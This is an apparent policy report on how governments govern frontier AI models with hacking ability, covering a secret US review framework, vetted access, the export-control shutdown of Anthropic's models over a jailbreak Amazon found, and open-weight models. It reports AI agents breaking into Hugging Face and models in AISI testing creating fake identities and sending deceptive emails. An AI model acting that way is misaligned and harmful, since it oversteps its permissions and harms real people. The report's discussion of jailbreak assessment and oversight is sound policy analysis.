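Officials roughly met the 1 August deadline, completing the framework by 3 August. The next day they presented it to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but they did not publish it. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking, but a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that the framework being unclassified didn't mean they would "broadcast" it to everyone. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

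What the public knows comes mostly from people briefed on the meetings, whose accounts appear in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework defines neither of the last two clearly.
- Open models are excluded.
- During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access.
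- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The limit on employees could discourage companies from taking part. AI companies use their unreleased models for their own research, and a month without the best one would slow that work. But if the review happens just before launch, staff may already have been using the model for months. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants companies to disclose sufficiently capable systems at any stage of development, which it calls a clarification of the order. That would also help with accidents during testing, such as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. It is less relevant to unskilled attackers, who can't reach an unreleased model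 unless it leaks.

Neither the NSA nor any developer appears to have publicly named a covered frontier model, and the threshold for being one remains classified. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

Two later announcements by the administration do not seem to have changed who can use the strongest models. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On 4 October, Trump created a task force under Jay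 Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

### How GPT-6 Astra reached the public

GPT-6 Astra was the first major test of the arrangement after August, because OpenAI had rated it "Critical" for hacking. On 1 September the company said that the model's advanced cyber functions would go first to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name them, according to Fortune (2026). Two days later OpenAI released the model broadly. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but that OpenAI blocked it from creating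 exploits. The company planned to open the advanced functions to more defenders later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra had gone through the company's "standard testing process" with the government, but wouldn't say what that involved (Fortune (2026)). Nothing suggests that officials approved individual customers this time. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks, and said this was to work on its own safeguards after the Hugging Face incident.

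| Model | First users | Public release | What stayed restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Fable 5 | Selected organisations, from April | Fable 5 only, 9 June | Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies, from 26 June | 9 July | A version with fewer refusals, for vetted defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers, early September | 3 September | Exploit creation and other advanced functions |
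| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not given | November | A version with fewer refusals, for approved professionals |

Selected users' exclusive access to a model shrank from about two months to two weeks, and then to a few days. By September, vetted defenders' advantage came mostly from being able to do things with the model that others couldn't, and much less from getting it earlier. The shorter wait helps ordinary customers, who want the model for work unrelated to security. But novices also get the public version almost immediately, so their access to its hacking ability depends on how well the safeguards work.

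### Testing in Britain and duties in Europe

Britain also relies on voluntary cooperation, but publishes much more. Companies give AISI access to their models even though it can't order them to delay a release. OpenAI provided GPT-5.4-Cyber to both AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, so that they could test the model's abilities and safeguards (OpenAI). Without AISI's published results, outsiders couldn't discuss Mythos and Astra in any detail. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI models for testing before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. In June, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

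Testing can cause harm. In July AISI gave two models internet access with important cyber safeguards turned off, and they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI is now adding network controls and live monitoring, which any government that wants to test such models also needs.

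The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures the scale of training, whereas the American one is meant to measure hacking ability. Developers can show that they comply by following a 2025 code of practice, which requires them to assess the risk of cyberattacks. The code specifically covers models that make it much easier for new attackers to get started, which is close to the concern about low-skilled actors.

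Developers in the EU don't need approval before they release a model. The European Commission can ask for information afterwards, impose fines, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | The NSA and other agencies | AISI | The developer, supervised by the Commission |
| Must developers take part? | No, under the June order | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
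| Are open-weight models covered? | Reportedly not by the framework | AISI tests some | Yes, if they have systemic risk |
| What the public can see | Very little | Many test results | Some documents from developers |

The European rules don't require vetted access. A developer could meet its duties by restricting users, strengthening safeguards or removing some of a model's ability, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves most of the judgement to the company, and the Commission may need a long time to show that a company judged badly.

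### Who is left out

The defenders selected for access tend to be large. A programme of twenty companies has room for few community banks, and a small software maker may never hear of it. To address this, the June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, run with industry, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes.

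A rural hospital might gain little from direct access to Mythos. It probably has nobody who could spend a week examining its software with the model, and it didn't write most of that software. If the makers of its operating system and medical records program have the model, they can fix flaws for every customer at once. This is the best argument for giving a few large companies access first. The argument is weaker for old equipment whose maker has gone out of business, and for passwords and settings that only the hospital can change.

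Allied countries have a stronger complaint, because their hospitals and banks run the same software as American ones and face the same criminals, yet it is unclear whether any foreign government counts as a trusted partner. OpenAI planned to give some international partners access to GPT-5.6 a week after the launch. AISI's access helps Britain judge the risk, but it doesn't let a water company use the model. Allied agencies already share intelligence on attackers, so excluding them from a defensive tool would be odd unless American officials think wider sharing makes leaks too likely.

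Independent researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them, find many serious security flaws. Some use pseudonyms or live in countries where a provider can't easily check documents. A provider can instead judge them by their record of responsibly reporting flaws, which is better evidence of their intentions than a passport. Newcomers have no such record, and some will now have to learn with tools that block their requests.

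Nolan reports that some smaller AI companies fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) describes a coalition from the left and right that wants the framework published. Stan also notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train models to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from the tests. These reasons don't justify hiding how the government picks its partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that government-funded research centres check the NSA's standards, since the NSA currently both sets and applies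 them. Security-cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The outside check would take more time, but publishing the criteria would add little work and would let a rejected utility find out why.

### How identity checks fail

Vetting can admit people who intend misuse or reject legitimate defenders, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access, of whom 100 are criminals and the rest are defenders. A check that catches 95% of the criminals and rejects 5% of the defenders would admit five criminals and turn away 495 defenders. A stricter check that catches 99% of the criminals but rejects 20% of the defenders would admit one criminal and turn away 1,980 defenders. These numbers are invented, but any programme with thousands of members will have to accept some criminals or lose many defenders.

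An identity check can admit real security professionals who go on to commit crimes. In December 2025, two Americans who had worked in the security industry pleaded guilty over a series of ransomware attacks, the US Justice Department announced. One had managed responses to security incidents, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs.

The easier route for a low-skilled attacker is to buy a stolen session token for someone else's approved account. A provider can reduce this risk by requiring a physical security key, asking users to sign in again before sensitive tasks, and limiting an account to certain machines. It can also require approved testers to name the systems they have permission to attack, although it can't easily confirm that permission.

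Vetting is useful even when it lets the wrong person in, because the provider knows whose account it was, can read the requests and can give the police a name. Having to submit a passport before asking for an exploit may deter novices in particular.

### Whether voluntary terms bind

The two think tanks that most clearly call the American arrangement compulsory are the liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now cooperate because they have seen what happens if they don't. Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models, and the company took them offline. The Foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6.

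They are persuasive about June. A company that had just watched a competitor lose its main product would find it hard to refuse a White House request, whatever the order said about licensing. The administration replied that OpenAI needed no clearance, which is legally correct but doesn't explain why officials were approving customers. The evidence since August is weaker. Astra's release looks much more like ordinary cooperation, and officials made the GPT-5.6 request before they had an agreed procedure. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government has become more restrained or companies have learned to satisfy it in private.

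An arrangement like this can be too weak as well as too strong. The framework contains no known penalty for a company that declines, and a developer with no government contracts might publish its model anyway. Companies can also change their programmes at any time. A competitor that skips the restricted stage gains customers, which gives the others a reason to shorten theirs. Voluntary testing has worked so far largely because only a few companies build the most capable models and all of them want good relations with Washington.

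Congress could replace informal pressure with a law. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that people can question its decisions. The Center for American Progress proposes letting the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Passing a law would be slow, and a detailed threshold written in 2026 might be useless by 2027. A law could stay current by setting the procedure and letting experts update the tests. This would also give companies a more reliable basis for planning than informal pressure from the White House.

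### Open-weight models

Vetting would have done little to stop the ARTEX attackers, who mostly used open Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, said the White House framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The framework depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek.

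Excluding open models is harder to defend when the models are American, because their developers could still act on a review before release. If the reports are accurate, the framework covers hosted models, which a provider can restrict or withdraw at any time, but not open models, which can't be recalled once released. An American company could then avoid review of a dangerous model by publishing its weights.

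Officials may have had practical reasons. American open models have been worse at hacking than the best closed ones, and many defenders depend on them. A formal review might also push developers and users towards Chinese alternatives, which would reduce American influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But these reasons support a quick, light review, and a voluntary one would put little burden on a company that could decline it.

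Developers can also use staged release for open models, as Z.ai did when it gave security partners GLM-5.3 two weeks before everyone else. Once the weights are public, novices can use the same model as approved professionals. Vetting users of closed models keeps the most advanced functions from novices only until an open model catches up, which has recently taken about four to seven months.

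## Export controls, prosecution and limits on hacking tools

Vetted access works only if AI companies cooperate, but governments can act without their consent by requiring export licences, prosecuting people who break into computers, and taking action against those who supply hacking tools. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two AI models, and the public lost access to one of the world's most capable models for nearly three weeks.

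### How an export control reaches a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company that wants to export a controlled item must ask BIS for a licence.

An export can take place without anything leaving the country. If an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer at its office in California, the rules treat the disclosure as an export to India, known as a deemed export, because the engineer could take that knowledge home. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. The rules don't treat American citizens or permanent residents as foreign.

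BIS normally controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also require one company to get a licence for a particular item by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation.

Giving a foreign national a model's weights would probably count as a release, because the weights are the technology. Answering a foreign user's question is much less clearly a release, since the user sees only the reply. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS doesn't have that power yet.

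The government's best reply is probably that access to a model slowly releases its technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with compiled programs, the form of software that computers run. The deemed-export rule exempts them, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct their source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. That argument seems more promising for a model that can write exploits, but Commerce's June letter restricted the models and didn't mention their answers.

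### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials suggested that he speak to the Treasury Secretary,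 Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. The agency replied that it thought users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model.

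Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

### The government's reasons

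Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't say in the letter how those users would get the models or what they would do with them.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave more details the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the barrier between the public model and the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks argued that the flaw could hardly be minor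 if it let people use what Anthropic itself treated as a cyberweapon.

This is the strongest part of the government's case. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public for two months because of what it could do, and it justified releasing Fable 5 by pointing to the safeguards. If those safeguards had failed, the same reasoning would have supported withdrawing the model.

Officials also felt that Anthropic hadn't taken them seriously. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official accusing the company of "recklessness", and reports that the government had told it this release would be the first test of the 2 June executive order. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them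 for hours to work with ...". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Trust between the administration and Anthropic had already weakened over Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company's access soon after the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any links to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

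The White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to anonymous sources in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the sources are right, the suspicion would explain why Commerce relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and why it restricted Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak.

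In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked who did the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the law didn't require them to.

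### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. It said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were minor and already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company thought that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

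Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8) could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask and the government's response seemed far out of proportion. About 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

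The company's account has weak points. Its first statement said only that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities, while its 30 June account also mentioned exploit code. The company also ran the comparison with other models itself. According to Fox Business, officials believed the failure was much wider, and that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If that were true, it would matter little that Haiku could reproduce one demonstration.

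The available evidence favours Anthropic on this point. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks, so its reported opinion of the original safeguards weakens the government's position. The NSA's review may contain evidence of something worse, but outsiders can't check it.

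### The return and its conditions

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes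 that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more innocent programming work. Some users complained within days that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

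When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that the company said could find the same vulnerabilities. So the new classifier ended the dispute but may have done little to stop anyone from getting the information in Amazon's report. This supports Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak added little, but it also makes the classifier look partly like a concession to officials.

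### What the controls prevented and what they cost

Nobody has publicly connected an attack to the Amazon technique, before or after the shutdown. Anyone who wanted the same help could have used several other models during those weeks. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the directive.

Fable 5 had been public for only four days when it was suspended, so the controls could still have prevented misuse through a wider jailbreak that nobody had found yet. None was known by 30 June, but outsiders had had little chance to look for one during the previous three weeks or so. The clearer benefits are the promises of earlier testing and faster reporting. Anthropic already cooperated with government testers and might have agreed to much of this without having its models suspended, although the pressure probably made it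 move faster.

The directive also harmed defenders. Mythos 5 was meant to help selected organisations find their own vulnerabilities, but they lost access for two weeks because of a jailbreak in a different version, and foreign partners waited longer to get it back. Ordinary customers had no warning, and one with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive. European politicians called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If allied countries turn to open models as a result, the United States will have less control over who uses advanced AI.

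Export controls are also poorly suited to the risk from low-skilled attackers because they restrict access by nationality. Under the directive, a security engineer at a British hospital needed a licence, but an American teenager who wanted to attack the hospital did not. The directive stopped beginners in the United States from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A company that verified nationality could have complied and still served American attackers.

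### Whether a narrow jailbreak is grounds for recall

Officials may have reason to act on a narrow jailbreak, because on the first day they can't know whether it is an isolated fault or a sign that the safeguards are failing more generally. If the model is dangerous enough, a pause of a few days while someone checks may be worth the disruption. But such a pause needs a deadline and an agreed way to settle the question, and the June directive had neither.

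Recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would be unworkable as a general standard, because security researchers expect to find such jailbreaks in every model. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts gets through is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A government that recalled models on this basis would have to recall all of them or choose between companies on other grounds. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't a national security threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. That standard applies to the underlying model and doesn't explain why a jailbreak that yielded what weaker models already offered should trigger a recall.

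After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale with four criteria for the severity of jailbreaks. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements based on what the companies and officials have said publicly.

| Criterion | Question | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much does it add to existing tools? | Low |
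| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Probably low, though officials disagreed |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work would an attack still take? | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily could others get the technique? | Probably easily |

The scale is useful for judging the risk from beginners, because a jailbreak makes them more dangerous only if it is easy to find and use and gives them something they couldn't get elsewhere. The Amazon technique seems to have been easy to find but to have offered almost nothing new. A government could reasonably reserve recalls for jailbreaks that score highly on both ease and capability gain and that the developer can't fix quickly. It shouldn't leave the scoring to AI companies, because they lose money whenever a model goes offline.

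Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Critics in Congress wanted much the same. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria Commerce had used and whether it had evaluated other models the same way.

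### Earlier controls on hacking software and model weights

Governments have struggled before to write an export rule that stops attackers without obstructing defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members agreed to control systems for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. They were mainly worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

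Security researchers objected strongly when BIS proposed a strict American version in 2015. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small exploit to prove it is real, and this can look the same as the technology the rule was meant to control. Researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. BIS dropped that version. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response, after talks in which Moussouris advised the American delegation. The United States adopted its own rule several years later, with broad exceptions for security work.

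The first American control on AI models themselves was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly concerned chips, but it also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, so a company could avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

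In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So when Commerce sent its June letter, the administration had already said it would not enforce the only category written for AI weights, which may be why Commerce relied on other powers.

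The November rule also tightens control over remote computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not models. The rule could slow the Chinese companies that train open models, but it does not affect models that are already available.

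### Prosecution and the other instruments

Governments have several other ways to interrupt the spread of hacking ability. Each works on a different channel.

| Instrument | Channel it reaches | Legal basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control on a hosted model | Access through the provider | US export law, disputed for remote access | Sorts users by nationality |
| Prosecution of users | Any, after an attack | Computer-crime laws | Police must identify and reach the suspect |
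| Action against resellers | Stolen or resold access | Computer-crime laws, civil suits, terms of use | New resellers replace old ones |
| Removal from code-sharing sites | Free tools | Mostly the site's own terms | Copies survive |
| Limits on open weights | Downloadable models | EU AI Act; no settled basis in the US | Foreign developers and existing copies |
| Pall Mall Process | Commercial hacking tools | A voluntary code | Doesn't bind criminals or free projects |

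Prosecution has the firmest legal basis. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act make unauthorised access a crime whatever tool the attacker used, so neither country needs a new offence for AI. The British law also covers people who make or supply a tool intending others to commit such crimes with it. Courts have already sentenced beginners who used AI. In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave a suspended prison sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used generative AI to create malicious software.

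Beginners may be easier to catch than professionals, because hiding one's identity also takes skill. But many attackers live in countries that won't extradite them, and prosecutors act only after the harm is done. If AI lets one beginner attack hundreds of organisations in a week, an arrest a year later protects few of them, although it may discourage other attackers.

Broad computer-crime laws can also frighten honest researchers, who sometimes test systems without clear permission. In December 2025 Britain's security minister said the government was looking at a legal defence for people who find and report flaws responsibly. Such a defence would matter more as AI helps more amateurs find flaws, because many will have no employer or lawyer to advise them.

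Companies can sue resellers without waiting for the police. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen keys to sell access to its hosted AI service, and a court let it seize a website the group used. The group's customers mostly wanted to make abusive images, but the same approach would work against people who sell access for hacking. It works less well against resellers in China or Russia, who may ignore an American court and can quickly set up a new site.

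Code-sharing sites remove tools mainly under their own rules. In March 2021 GitHub deleted a researcher's demonstration exploit for Microsoft's email server software while attackers were breaking into thousands of servers. Researchers complained, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then changed its policy to allow security tools with both good and bad uses, but kept the power to restrict material that directly supports an ongoing attack. This compromise seems sensible, but removing a tool doesn't always stop it from spreading. ARTEX kept spreading after its developer removed it. Removal probably works best in the first hours, before many people have copied a tool, but a site has the least evidence of misuse then.

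The Pall Mall Process deals with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools, mostly to governments. Britain and France launched it in February 2024, and in April 2025 a group of states endorsed a voluntary code of practice on how they buy, use and regulate such tools. If governments demand better security from their suppliers, the process could reduce the number of expert tools that leak to criminals, as EternalBlue did. It has much less influence over a hacking framework that an individual publishes for free.

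### Proposals to limit open weights

Limits on open-weight models would address the route that matters most to beginners, but they are the hardest limits to design. During 2026 some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Lawfare reports that the ideas included making companies liable for hosting such models, and that Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions.

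A ban on Chinese models would mainly affect people who obey the law. American security companies would stop using the models, but criminals could still download them from foreign sites or get copies from each other. Making hosting companies liable might hinder criminals more. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting seems to be one of these, at least for the largest models, though criminals could still use foreign hosts.

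A licence requirement for American models would have to apply before release, because export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. That could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

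The industry's letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that a developer loses control of weights once they are released. Tech Policy Press also calls a ban a terrible idea, but it wants developers of open models to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models would have to. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority so that users have an alternative to Chinese ones. Honest users might switch to the safer models, but attackers would have no reason to.

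Action by China could do more than any of these measures, since most of the capable open models are Chinese. In October 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS, an American think tank, described as a possible sign that it was moving away from its long support for open models. Controls on future releases wouldn't withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, but they could stop the next generation of models from becoming available to everyone within months.

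### Bills before Congress

Most of the newest proposals are American, and several would give the government clearer powers than the Commerce Department had in June. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

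Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, a right of appeal that Anthropic lacked. The negotiators had not published a text, and one of them, Senator Ted Cruz, said the work concerned biological or nuclear threats. If the final bill covers only those, it might not apply to a model that lets beginners hack hospitals.

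A narrower bill from October would have NIST write guidance on defending models against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance would be voluntary, but providers have a commercial reason to follow it. Methods for spotting distillers who hide behind many accounts could also expose some of the resellers that supply criminals.

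## Whether restricting access gives defenders enough time

Restricting a hosted model protects people only until an open-weight model matches it. Supporters of vetted access can accept this and still argue that the delay is useful, because defenders who get the model first can find and fix flaws before low-skilled actors have the same capability.

Restricting access gives defenders enough time to deal with a particular flaw only if a defender finds it, someone writes a fix, and every organisation that runs the software installs the fix before the head start ends, because an organisation without the fix remains vulnerable.

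### How long the head start lasts

LRQA, a consultancy that sells security services, published *The Defender's Window* after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The report makes a "12-18 month case for fundamentals" before the window closes. That estimate already looks too long for writing exploits, because the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at this task in under five months.

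Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said on 2 June that frontier models were already finding flaws inside the UK government that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*).

Defenders who rely on a restricted model can also lose it. A commentary published by RUSI argues that organisations will need these tools to meet the new minimum standard of defence, because human experts can't simply replace them. It also argues that this need could leave Britain dependent on the companies that make the tools. When the US government suspended Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's partners lost at least two weeks of their head start.

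Finding flaws may depend less on having the best model than supporters of restriction assume. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine British government organisations used frontier models to search their own public code. It reports that many near-frontier models scan code about as well as frontier ones if people divide the work into well-defined steps. A software maker outside the vetted programmes can therefore start with a near-frontier model, but so can an attacker. Restriction probably gives defenders more time against the later parts of an attack, where the strongest models have had a clearer lead.

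### Writing the fixes

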